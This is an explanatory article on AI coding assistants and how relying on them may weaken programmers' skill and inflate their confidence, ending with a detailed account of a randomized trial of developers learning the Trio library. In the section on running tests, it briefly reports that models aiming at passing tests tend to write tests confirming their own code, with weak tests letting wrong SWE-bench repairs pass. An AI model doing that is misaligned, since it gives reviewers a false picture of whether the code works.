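# AI coding assistants, programmer skill and misplaced confidence

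## AI coding tools and what it takes to check their code

An AI coding assistant helps people write software. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Programmers give it the start of a program, a question or a task in plain English, and it produces code. GitHub released a preview of Copilot, the best known of the early assistants, in June 2021. Five years later, engineers at some companies write little code themselves and spend their time instructing these tools and judging the results.

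Researchers worry that programmers who rely on an AI assistant may learn less or forget what they knew. They also worry that these programmers may believe their code is more secure, or their work faster, than it is. Both worries matter because somebody has to decide whether AI-written code is fit for use, and that person needs to understand the code.

### What the programmer still does

A small coding task might be to make a web shop's checkout accept discount codes. When a customer enters a code that has not expired, the price falls by a set percentage.

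With line completion, the programmer begins writing the function (a named piece of program that does one job) herself. The tool suggests the next line or few lines, and she presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. She has already decided where the discount belongs in the program and what the function takes in and gives back, and she sees the tool's code in small pieces.

With a chat assistant, a programmer describes a function in English and gets the whole function at once, often with an explanation. Users of the early chatbots copied the answer into their own files, ran it and pasted any error message back into the chat. Editors such as Cursor, from 2023 on, put the chat next to the code and let her review each change before applying it. She no longer writes the lines herself, but she still divides the job into parts and fits them together.

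A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, needs only an instruction like "add discount codes to the checkout". The agent searches the project's files, edits as many as needed, runs the tests, tries again if they fail and presents a finished change. The programmer is left to supervise, which means instructing the tool, checking its code and deciding whether to use it.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents for about 40 minutes each, on tasks from the developers' own projects, and then asked them to diagram how they worked. Starting from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's scheme for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots, the researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (prompting the agent again to correct it), fixing by hand, and updating the notes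 that guide the agent next time. They added waiting and reviewing to Sheridan's scheme. While an agent ran, some participants followed its output, some started work with another agent, and one reported watching YouTube. Developers who don't follow the output first see the code after the agent has finished writing it.

People also vary widely in how carefully they check the code. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for a style in which the programmer forgets that the code exists and only checks whether the program runs. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), takes its definition from the programmer Simon Willison, who says that a person who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote all of it. Delegation is a broader term for having the AI write the code and accepting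 it with little or no work of one's own. It is possible with any of these tools but easiest with an agent.

### How much code AI writes

The highest figures come from companies that sell the tools. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of its code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic later put Claude's share of contributions to its code in September 2026 at more than 90%, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

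These figures are all self-reported, and they count different things. Anthropic's June figure covers lines that reached production code, the code that runs the company's products, while its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experiments. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define "contribution" in its prospectus and acknowledged there that no third party had verified several of its metrics. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier round of such claims and concluded that AIs were not writing 90% of the company's code.

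*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) provides an independent estimate, though it is older than the company figures and covers a different population. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and ran it over 80 million contributions to public projects on GitHub, the largest host of shared code. They estimated that by December 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions from developers in the United States. The company figures may well be right for those companies, but they are poor guides to software in general.

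These shares measure adoption, not productivity, as Michels and colleagues stress, but they give an idea of how much code there is to check. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged (added to the shared code) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers still spent the same number of hours on review, each line would get an eighth as much review time. They can spend some of the time they save on writing code on reading it, but the company also says that human review has become a bottleneck. It now runs an automated Claude reviewer over proposed changes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in a survey sponsored by a seller of review software, 47% of respondents said their organisations also rely on agents to review the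 code those agents wrote.

### Checking a proposed change

Suppose that the agent in the web shop returns this function, in Python, together with two tests:

```python
def amount_due(total, code, now):
    if now > code.expires:
        return total
    return total - total * code.percent / 100
```

In words: if the present moment is later than the code's expiry, charge the full price; otherwise take off the percentage.

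**Reading** comes first. The programmer usually sees a "diff", which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. To follow this one she needs to know Python, which is easy, and how the shop stores its dates, which the diff does not show. Suppose the database stores "valid until 30 June" as midnight at the start of 30 June. At ten that morning the expiry time has already passed, so a customer with a valid code pays full price. A programmer who knows Python but doesn't know how the database stores dates will miss the error.

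**Running the tests** means running small programs that call the function with known inputs and compare its results with the right answers. The agent's tests try a code that expired last year and one that is good for another year, and both tests pass. Choosing which cases to test, here the last day itself, is a skill that depends on knowing what the shop promised its customers. Michels and colleagues write that a model that aims at a passing set of tests will tend to write tests that confirm its own code. They cite an audit of 30 leading agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, in which about one in five "solved" repairs was wrong and had passed because the tests were weak.

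**Reviewing** means checking that the change does what it was meant to do and fits the rest of the system. For the discount feature, a reviewer would ask whether the discount comes off before or after tax, whether a customer can use one code twice, whether somebody could guess valid codes by trying thousands of them, and whether the agent has altered a file unrelated to discounts. Answering these questions takes knowledge of the business, the program's overall design and how attackers work. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan never captures everything the developer intends, that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that the guesses only become visible during review.

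**Debugging** begins when something fails, such as when a customer reports a fault. The programmer has to reproduce the fault, think of possible causes and rule them out one at a time. To do this she needs to understand how the program runs step by step, which takes more than recognising sound code on sight. She may also hand the complaint back to the agent, which often works, but she then has to judge whether the repair removed the cause or only the symptom.

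**Approving** means deciding to merge a change. The programmer must judge how much harm a mistake would do, how hard it would be to undo, and how well she understands the change. Leaking customers' addresses, for example, is worse than showing a wrong discount for a day because the leak can't be undone. Misplaced confidence leads to faulty software when she thinks she understands a change she has only skimmed and so stops checking too early.

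In practice the steps overlap and repeat. Park and colleagues also sorted 1,114 excerpts from 30 online discussions among developers by stage of supervision. Of these, 366 were about review and 40 about fixing code by hand. The researchers chose threads with a lot of talk about supervision, so the counts reflect what these developers discuss, not how they spend their time. One recurring demand on developers was to keep an adequate understanding of code they had not written.

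### Learning, keeping and understanding

Public argument about these tools tends to run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question concerns skill formation, which means gaining an ability that a person can later use without the tool. If a junior programmer who has never worked with dates has the agent write the discount function, the question is whether she could write the next one alone.

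Another concerns skill atrophy, the loss of an ability through disuse. Her senior colleague wrote such functions for ten years and has written none for the past year. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. These are cases of disuse, but finding out whether they also lost skill requires testing people at more than one point in time, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect atrophy.

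The remaining question concerns comprehension, which means knowing what a particular piece of code does, why it does it and what a change to it would do. A programmer can have skill without comprehension, or the reverse. The senior colleague may still have all her skills but not know what happens on 30 June, because she did not read the change. The junior may understand this function perfectly after a good explanation but be unable to write another next week. So a poor score on a quiz about code that an AI has just written is not by itself evidence that programmers are losing their abilities.

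Researchers measure skill by having participants work without the AI tool after a period of work or study. Participants write a program, repair a faulty one or answer questions, and the researchers score the results with automatic tests or a marking scheme. Comprehension questions are about a given piece of code, such as what it returns for a certain input, where the fault is, or which line has to change if the requirements change. Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, but participants can answer them by recognizing the right option. Explaining or modifying the code is harder for participants, and marking their answers takes more judgment.

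Researchers measure confidence by asking participants to rate how sure they are that their code is correct or secure, or to estimate their own score or working time. A high rating alone doesn't show that confidence is misplaced, since the person may be right, so researchers have to compare these answers with measured results.

### How trials compare people

Programmers who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who do not in experience, employer or enthusiasm, and any of these could explain a difference in skill. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people or tasks to conditions by chance. These differences then even out on average, so the researchers can attribute any remaining difference in results to the condition.

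In an invented example, 80 programmers learn to handle dates in an unfamiliar language, 40 with an assistant and 40 without. All then take the same test with no assistant. Those who learned with the assistant average 62 points out of 100, and the others average 70. This is a between-subjects design because it compares different people.

The difference is 8 points, but another 80 programmers would have produced a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: if researchers ran the trial again and again and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The width depends on how much individuals vary and on how many take part. If the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 16 points in both groups, the interval is roughly

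8 ± 2 × 16 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 8 ± 7,

or from 1 to 15 points. With 20 people in each group it would run from about −2 to 18. Such an interval includes zero, so the trial could not rule out that the assistant made no difference. Nor would it show that the assistant was harmless, because a loss of 18 points would fit the data as well as a gain of 2.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers also report a standardized effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the spread of individual results. Here it is 8/16 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer in the assistant group did better than about 31% of those who learned without an assistant, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples, which makes little difference with 80 people.

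Now suppose everyone had also predicted their own score, and the assistant group expected 75 on average and the other group 72. The assistant group would have overestimated its score by 13 points and the other group by 2, mostly because the assistant group scored lower.

In a within-subjects design, each person works under both conditions, such as one exercise with the assistant and one without, in random order. Each programmer is compared with herself, so the large differences between people drop out of the comparison. If 40 programmers do this and again score 8 points lower on average with the assistant, and the differences between each person's two scores have a standard deviation of 12, the interval narrows to 8 ± 4 with half as many participants. The drawback is carry-over, because people still remember in the second exercise what they learned in the first. This is often tolerable when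 studying speed, but it usually makes the design unsuitable for studying learning, because the learning that carries over is what the study is trying to measure. Effect sizes from the two designs may not be directly comparable, because some researchers divide by the spread of the scores (8/16 = 0.5) and others by the spread of the differences (8/12 = 0.67), which makes the same 8 points look like a larger effect.

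## Why using an assistant might weaken skill and raise confidence

Most of the reasons to expect AI assistants to harm their users predate the assistants. They come from research on control rooms and on how programmers work, and from the psychology of memory and self-assessment. This research leads to predictions that a trial could test, but it doesn't prove that programmers are losing skill or judgement.

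### Skills that operators no longer practise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial plant can weaken the skills its operators need when the automation fails. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and enough knowledge of the process to diagnose the fault, but the operator practises neither while the automation works. Her manual control deteriorates, so even if she was once experienced, she may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner would. Her knowledge also becomes harder to recall because she seldom uses it. Since failures usually involve unusual conditions, she needs more skill than average to handle them, despite being out of practice.

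If programmers resemble these operators, an engineer who has delegated coding to agents for a year should be worse at repairing a fault by hand than she was before, and worse than colleagues who kept writing code. Engineers who started out with agents should do worse still. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. By the same reasoning, an engineer repairing code she never watched being written should be slow at first, even if her skills are intact.

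Attention is a separate problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source on which little happened, and she expected operators to monitor poorly after a long run without trouble. If the same holds for programmers, reviewers will find a smaller share of the faults as the tools improve. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a 2026 paper on governing AI coding, separates complacency, or reduced vigilance, from the decay of skill. A trial could tell them apart by warning half the reviewers that the code contains a fault. If the warned reviewers find a fault that the others miss, the others were inattentive. If both groups miss it, they lack skill or comprehension.

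The analogy between plant operators and programmers is imperfect. An operator may have seconds to act, whereas a programmer often has hours, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. She also bases her argument that thinking skills decay on general facts about memory, asking readers to recall a school subject they have neglected for years, rather than on tests of operators before and after automation.

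### Knowledge that is missing from the program text

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of the particular program they are building. He called this knowledge a "theory", in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how to adapt the program to a new demand. Naur thought that no documentation could fully convey this, because adapting a program means seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already does, and he did not believe that anyone could reduce such resemblances to rules.

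His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the annotated code, extensive design notes, and personal advice from group A. But in several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, ignoring facilities that the notes discussed at length. Group A immediately saw the problem and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

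Writing code builds a programmer's theory of the program because it forces her to make decisions. A programmer who writes the web shop's discount function has to ask what time a discount code expires on its last day. If an agent writes the function, nobody has to ask, and the program may run for years without anyone having a theory of it. Naur called such a program dead because, although it still produces useful results, nobody can respond intelligently when it has to change.

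On this account, delegation should only slightly reduce programmers' ability to answer questions they can settle by reading the code, such as what a function returns. It should do more harm to their ability to explain why the code is as it is and to decide where a new requirement belongs. When programmers change code without the theory, their changes should pass the tests but make the program harder to change later. Anyone who inherits a human colleague's code without talking to the colleague should have the same trouble. To attribute these problems to AI, researchers therefore need to compare AI-written code with code written by another person, as well as with code that participants wrote themselves.

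Some recent work disputes that the theory has to stay in someone's head. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) builds on the view that well-written prose can convey it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory must be stored outside them, mainly in code that people can inspect and run. This may work for many design decisions, but a reader who sees code comparing a date with midnight can't tell from it whether the shop intended that comparison. Naur complained that advocates of programming methods had never run controlled experiments, but he didn't run any himself. One such experiment could give two groups of newcomers the same design notes, let one group also spend an hour with the program's author, and ask both to extend the program.

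### Learning by producing answers

People tend to remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. In experiments on this "generation effect", some participants fill in the missing letters of a word while others read the whole word, and then both groups take a memory test. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of 86 studies with an average effect size of 0.40. It also cites averages of 0.50 and 0.56 for recalling material compared with rereading it. *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* reports that the advantage of generating an answer grows with the delay before the test.

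Psychologists disagree about why people remember items they generate better than items they read. Perhaps people who do both pay more attention to the items they must generate. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* reports a pooled difference in memory of 0.144 when the same people did both, but 0.073 when one group read and another generated. A programmer who uses an assistant for everything is more like someone in the group that only read, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

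Programmers also have to work through errors. When the function doesn't return the full price as expected, the programmer has to work out which of her beliefs was wrong. Bainbridge thought that useful knowledge of a process develops only through this kind of use and feedback. When an agent writes the code, runs the tests and fixes its own failures, the programmer neither produces the answer nor works through the errors. People who delegate should therefore score lower on a later test without the tool, especially after a delay and on questions about finding faults. A trial in which developers learned Trio, a Python library, is relevant because it measured both their quiz scores and the number of errors they encountered.

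The memory research also gives a reason to expect the opposite for some users. Chen and colleagues argue that generating answers helps with simple material but can hurt when a learner must hold many connected elements in mind at once. A novice may have to handle a dozen such elements in the equation 2*x* + 5 = 3, which an expert recognises as a single element. They describe a study of students who learned to troubleshoot electrical circuits, a task similar to debugging. On a delayed test, students who had only studied worked solutions outperformed those who had alternated between studying worked solutions and solving problems themselves. The benefit of generation is unreliable even with ordinary reading material. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* found it on one measure in one of seven experiments.

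A beginner facing complicated code may well learn more from studying a good AI solution than from struggling alone, while an experienced programmer may learn more from writing her own. But the beginner has to study the solution, because if she accepts it unread, she has neither solved the problem nor worked through an example.

### Why understanding feels deeper than it is

Most people think they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which participants rated their understanding of 48 items, then rated themselves lower after writing step-by-step explanations of four. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have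 found the illusion in experts too.

One likely source of misplaced confidence is confusing knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, which *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses. Another is confusing what one knows with what one can easily look up. *Too humble for words* recounts that when people have internet access, they rate their ability to answer factual questions without it more highly. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* explains that people also judge what they know by cues such as how smoothly a task went.

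An assistant supplies all of these cues. The programmer asks for a discount function and gets tidy code with a clear explanation. She tries it and it works, so she knows how to use it. The assistant can answer further questions, and the task goes smoothly. None of this requires her to work out what happens on 30 June. Bainbridge similarly worried that control-room operators might learn little from displays so clear that they could take in the information without thinking. If she was right, the ease that makes people feel they have learned also reduces how much they learn.

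Some experiments suggest that AI can give people misplaced confidence. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students became more confident after using ChatGPT even when some of its advice was wrong. Prompting students to reflect reduced their acceptance of bad advice. The researchers did not vary how fluent the advice was, so they could not tell whether fluency caused the confidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites work by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI model's decisions felt they understood the model but predicted its next decisions poorly.

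The prediction for programmers is that an AI's explanation raises their sense of understanding more than their scores, and that this sense falls when they have to explain the code or predict what it does with a new input. People overrate their understanding of zips even without AI, so a trial has to show that the gap between how well programmers think they understand the code and how well they score is wider with an assistant than without. Researchers should also ask programmers separately how much they trust the code and how well they understand it. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* points out that AI can improve the product without improving the user's understanding as much, so a programmer may be right to trust the code more while still overestimating how well she understands it.

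### The compiler comparison

Losing skill and understanding matters only if they were worth keeping, and compilers give a reason to doubt that. Programmers once wrote assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. Once compilers could produce good assembly from languages like C, that skill became irrelevant, as *LLMs are compilers* puts it. Everything that Bainbridge and Naur warned of happened to assembly. Programmers lost practice, later generations never acquired the skill, and hardly anyone now understands the instructions that their programs become. Yet few programmers would go back to writing assembly. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, the only people who still think in machine code build compilers, runtimes and chips, or write exploits.

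*LLMs are compilers* argues that language models are the next such step, with English as the source language, and that they will eventually be as reliable as compilers. Compilers were once unreliable too, and tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* recalls one from Microsoft that mishandled variable declarations in loops. On this view, a programmer who knows what the shop needs still has the most valuable part of Naur's theory, the part about the world. She can write it as a specification and leave the checking to tests and other AI tools.

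The usual reply is that compilers are deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, and language models are not. duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes the software author Martin Fowler, who could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and find the same bugs each time. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* answers that threads, caches and memory management are unpredictable too, and that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. This answer seems right but incomplete. A deterministic tool can still make the same mistake every time, and code that varies from day to day does no harm if all of it meets the specification.

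Programmers rely on a compiler to preserve the meaning of their code. The definition of C determines what a correct translation must do, so a C compiler's output is either right or wrong, and it is seldom wrong. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* observes that when a program misbehaves, the programmer is far more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have hit a compiler bug. She can therefore debug the source and ignore the assembly.

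Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) tests whether a model preserves meaning when translating simple code. An engineer at the security company had three leading models of the time translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a whole number. All three produced `return n + 1`. On most machines, the largest value this type of C integer can hold is 2,147,483,647. C doesn't define what happens when 1 is added to that value, whereas Python returns a larger number. None of the responses included any mention of this difference. No model could have translated the function exactly without information about what its programmer expected at the limit.

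English leaves much more open than C does. "Add discount codes to the checkout" could describe a program that accepts a code on its last day or one that rejects it, and even a model that never made mistakes would have to pick one. Programmers can close such gaps by specifying more, but *Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages altogether, derives a threshold of specificity beyond which natural language cannot be more concise than a formal language. At that point they are more or less programming again. In *Djinnlang* (2026), which comes closest to a real compiler, programmers write only formal specifications, which must be proven unambiguous, and a model supplies the code together with a proof. Nobody then needs to read the code, but the cost is high for now and somebody still has to understand the specification.

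Most teams use tests instead of proofs. The Trail of Bits engineer describes a case in which a developer's copy of Vendetect, a tool the engineer had written, crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the existing tests failed. The real cause was a pair of file names that differed only in capital letters, which the developer's Mac treated as the same. The tests exposed the bad repair, which supports supervising through tests. But the engineer made the diagnosis, knowing that the function could never call itself more than a few times. Experiments are needed to find out how many faults tests catch in a real project when people understand little of the code.

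### Faults written and faults that escape

Compilers show that losing comprehension can be harmless, and a formula shows when:

faults that escape = faults written × (1 − share detected)

A coding agent can make fewer faults than a team would and still leave more in the released software, because the team may understand the agent's code less well and miss a larger share of its faults. Suppose a team writes a feature by hand, makes ten faults and detects 80% of them before release, so two reach customers. With an agent, the same feature contains only four faults, but the team detects only 40% of them, so an average of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 reach customers.

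For no more than two faults to escape, the team must detect at least 1 − 2/(faults written):

| Faults written | Share the team must detect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 2 or fewer | 0% |

If the agent writes four faults, the team's detection rate can fall from 80% to 50% without more faults getting through. If detection falls to 40%, the agent can write at most 3.3 faults on average for this to hold. If it writes two or fewer, the team could stop checking altogether, which is roughly how programmers treat compilers.

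People don't have to find all the faults themselves. If tests alone catch half of the four faults, the team breaks even without understanding any of the code. Two AI reviewers that each catch 30% would also be enough if their misses are independent, because 4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.96 faults would escape. If both miss the same faults, as the three models did with the C function, 2.8 escape and the second reviewer adds nothing.

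The number of faults an agent writes and the share the team detects may not be independent. If the agent improves from four faults to three, and the team relaxes so much that detection drops from 50% to 20%, the number of undetected faults rises from 2 to 2.4. Bainbridge described this loss of vigilance during long runs without trouble. A team that uses the agent to ship twice as many features also doubles its undetected faults unless each feature has fewer faults or the team detects a larger share of them.

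The formula gives a leaked address list the same weight as a wrong discount. It also leaves out repair, which takes longer when nobody understands how the program works or why it was written that way. And it covers only a single moment. If skills decay with disuse, people will detect a smaller share of errors over the years as practised reviewers lose skill or leave.

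## The randomized trial of developers learning a new library

How many faults a team detects depends partly on what its members have learned, and many programmers now learn with an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether this reduces how much they learn. Fifty-two Python programmers did two small tasks with a library that was new to them, half with an AI chat assistant and half without, and then all took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored lower on average and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

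### Two tasks in Trio

A library is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use. Programmers often pick up a new one at work by doing a small job with it. The library in the trial, Trio, is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. An invented example shows most of what the participants had to learn:

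```python
async def greet(name, delay):
    await trio.sleep(delay)
    print("Hello", name)

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(greet, "Ada", 2)
        nursery.start_soon(greet, "Ben", 1)
    print("Done")
```

The word `async` marks a function that can pause, and `await` makes it wait until something has finished. A "nursery" is a block in which a program starts several tasks, and the program leaves the block only when all of them have ended. This program greets Ben after one second and Ada after two, then prints "Done". Greeting them one after the other would take three seconds instead of two.

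Beginners easily make two mistakes here because calling an `async` function only creates an object called a coroutine, which doesn't run until the program awaits it. If the programmer leaves out `await` before `trio.sleep(delay)`, both greetings appear immediately and Python warns that the coroutine was never awaited. If she writes `nursery.start_soon(greet("Ada", 2))`, she passes Trio a coroutine instead of the function itself, and the program stops with an error.

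In the first task, participants wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, starter code, short explanations of the concepts and web search. They had at most 35 minutes for both tasks. The AI group also had a sidebar chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant had access to the participant's code and could produce a full, correct solution to either task on request. The researchers told both groups to work as fast as they could and encouraged the AI group to use the assistant.

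The participants came from a crowd-work platform and each received a flat 150 dollars. All of them had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly, had tried AI coding tools and had never used Trio. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's summary of the trial, describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more. Because none of them had any skill with Trio to lose, the trial bears on skill formation but not on atrophy.

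### What the quiz tested

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven concepts:

- the keywords `async` and `await`
- starting tasks in Trio
- coroutines, and the warning about one that never ran
- opening and closing a nursery
- what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails
- collecting results from tasks that run at the same time, which takes some thought because `start_soon` returns nothing
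- predicting when each task starts and ends

Shen and Tamkin chose question types that reflect the skills needed to supervise AI-written code. Debugging questions contained faulty code, such as a program that opens a nursery incorrectly, because a supervisor has to notice when code is wrong and work out why. Code-reading questions tested whether developers understood what a piece of code does, which a supervisor needs to know before approving it. Conceptual questions covered the library's principles, because code can run and still use a library in a way its designers never intended.

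The researchers left out questions that required writing code, because participants would have lost points for syntax errors that a programmer can easily fix with a web search or an AI tool. That is reasonable in a study of supervision, but it means the trial doesn't show directly whether the participants could have written a Trio program on their own the next day.

### Lower scores in about the same time

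The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a standardized effect size of *d* = 0.738 (*p* = 0.010). The *p*-value means that if the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 100 such trials. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant in the AI group did better than about 23% of those who worked without AI.

With 26 people per group the estimate is imprecise. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of 4.15/0.738 = 5.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly

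4.15 ± 2 × 5.6 × √(1/26 + 1/26) = 4.15 ± 3.1,

or from 1 to 7 points out of 27. At the low end the assistant cost people about one easy question, and at the high end a quarter of the quiz. A trial of this size also can't detect a small effect, because any gap of less than about 3.1 points would have fallen short of significance. Trials that do reach significance under such conditions tend to overestimate the effect, so a larger trial would more likely find a smaller gap than a bigger one.

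The groups differed slightly at the start by chance. Before the trial, six people in the control group and three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question test of asynchronous programming, a difference that favoured the control group. The AI group was faster on the warm-up exercise, which everyone did without AI, taking 6.5 minutes against the control group's 8. When Shen and Tamkin adjusted for warm-up time, the effect barely changed (*d* = 0.725).

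On average, the AI group took about 23 minutes for the two tasks and the control group about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.391). Four of the 26 control participants ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished it. The clock stopped at 35 minutes for those four, so the averages probably understate the time the assistant saved. Those four presumably also learned less of the second task's material, which would have lowered the control group's quiz average.

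The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. This breakdown was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in the plan they registered beforehand, and each type of question made up only part of a 14-question quiz. The control group also averaged higher at every level of coding experience. Graham Lee, a programmer who reviewed the paper in *Opinionated Read*, concludes from the chart of results by experience that developers with one to three years' experience worked much faster with AI and did not score significantly worse. The trial included only four such developers, two in each group, which is too few for the chart to support either conclusion about them.

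One explanation for the debugging gap is that the control group got more practice. Shen and Tamkin counted the errors that appeared when participants ran their code. The median was three in the control group and one in the AI group. Twelve participants had no errors, and only two of them were in the control group. Many errors were typing mistakes, which people learn little from. But control participants ran into far more errors specific to Trio, including the two shown above, and the quiz covered those concepts.

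This fits the prediction, from research on memory and on plant operators, that people who don't work through errors will be worse at finding them. But the trial did not vary the number of errors independently of the assistant, so it can't show that the errors caused the learning. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a critique by a software developer, objects that the participants who kept asking the assistant to fix their code spent the longest on the tasks and still scored worst. This is a problem for the idea that meeting errors is enough to learn, but less so for Shen and Tamkin's proposal that people learn by resolving errors themselves.

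### What "17% lower" means

Most accounts of the trial say the AI group scored 17% lower. That phrase has at least two possible meanings, and the published figures don't quite fit either.

Shen and Tamkin write that a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is a 17% difference, but 4.15/27 is 15.4%. Anthropic gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, which are 17 percentage points apart. But Anthropic describes the chart on the same page as showing about 50% and 65%, which agrees with the 4.15-point gap on the quiz. InfoQ (2026) repeated the 50% and 67%, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and elite skill, calls the result "a 17% reduction".

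In ordinary usage, "17% lower" is a relative difference, so that somebody who would have scored 65% scores 54%. The real relative difference is larger:

| Way of stating the gap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the quiz, from the points | 4.15 / 27 | 15.4 percentage points |
| Share of the quiz, from Anthropic's averages | 67% − 50% | 17 percentage points |
| Relative to the control group, from the points | 15.4 / 65.4 | 24% lower |
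| Relative to the control group, from Anthropic's averages | 17 / 67 | 25% lower |

The third row assumes an average of 50% for the AI group. Shen and Tamkin posted a revised version on 1 February 2026, but the only changes they list concern typos in the table of participants' backgrounds and a link to the registered plan. The safest summary is that the AI group scored about 15 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. The effect size of 0.738 is the same whether the difference is given in percentage points or in relative terms.

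### Four pilots

The researchers ran four pilot studies before the trial, and these explain several features of its design.

The first two took place on a different crowd-work platform, with five tasks instead of two. In the first, with 39 participants, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, typically by copying out the instructions and pasting back the result. In the second, with 107 participants, the researchers gave stricter warnings, but about 25% still did it. Such cheating makes the two groups more alike, so it tends to hide an effect of AI rather than create one. But it would have made the results impossible to interpret, and the platform offered no screen recording to catch it.

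The researchers therefore moved to a second platform. There, recordings from two pilots of 20 people each confirmed that the control groups had not used AI for the tasks or the quiz. The researchers also obtained recordings from 51 of the 52 participants in the main trial.

In the third pilot, participants scrolled back and forth through the quiz and worked out answers from code in other questions, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because people with AI had finished more tasks in the time and so had met more of the concepts. That would have made it harder to compare how much each group learned from a task.

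The fourth pilot, which used two tasks, found much larger effects than the main trial. The AI group finished faster (*d* = 1.11, *p* = 0.03) and scored far lower on the quiz (*d* = 1.7, *p* = 0.003). Only 60% of the control group completed both tasks, against 90% of the AI group, because several people got stuck on ordinary Python, such as formatting text. The researchers added hints on these points for the main trial. They also chose its sample size by assuming a quiz effect of 0.85, half the pilot's, because small pilots often overestimate effects. The main trial found an effect of 0.738, close to what they had assumed.

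The hints probably helped the control group more, since the AI group could already ask the assistant about syntax, so the similar working times are less informative than they look. In the pilot, where participants had to find such details themselves, as they would at work, the assistant saved a significant amount of time.

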